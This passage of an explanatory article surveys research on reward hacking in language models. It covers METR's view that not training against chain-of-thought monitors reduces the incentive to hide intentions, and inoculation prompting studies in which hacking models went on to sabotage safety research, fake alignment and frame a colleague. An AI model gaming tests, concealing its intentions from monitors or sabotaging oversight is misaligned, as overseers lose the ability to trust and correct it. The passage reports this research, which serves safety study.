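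For this reason, some developers use monitors to watch a model but leave the monitors' verdicts out of its reward. METR credits OpenAI for not training its models against what they write in their chain of thought, since this gives the models less incentive to hide their intentions. METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. If a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

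### Changing the training instructions

The last of these responses changes what the model is told about the reward and the exploit, but leaves both in place. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that had learned to exploit coding tasks in reinforcement learning went on to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which adds a sentence to the training instructions saying, in effect, that exploiting the tests is acceptable here. The models still exploited the tests, but the wider misbehaviour didn't follow.

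A plausible explanation is that the sentence makes the exploit part of what the model was asked to do, whereas without it each reward would reinforce disregarding instructions.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. They gave the models hints about the available exploits, and by the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. They then tested the models in other situations, including one where a model could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Without inoculation, the hacking models' misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across training runs. With inoculation, their scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

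Other results are less encouraging. Jose and Stastny note that in a separate 2026 replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. In an earlier post on the technique, Anthropic warned that it is hard to predict which sentence will work and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. A related proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), labels training prompts according to how the model's work will be evaluated, so that the model can learn how its behaviour should differ under stronger oversight. This proposal has been tested in only two small trials so far.

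Inoculation works only if the developer controls the instructions during training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to give the model the same idea beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged, so a developer who had only asked for its opinions would have expected the documents to help. But once the model had learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.
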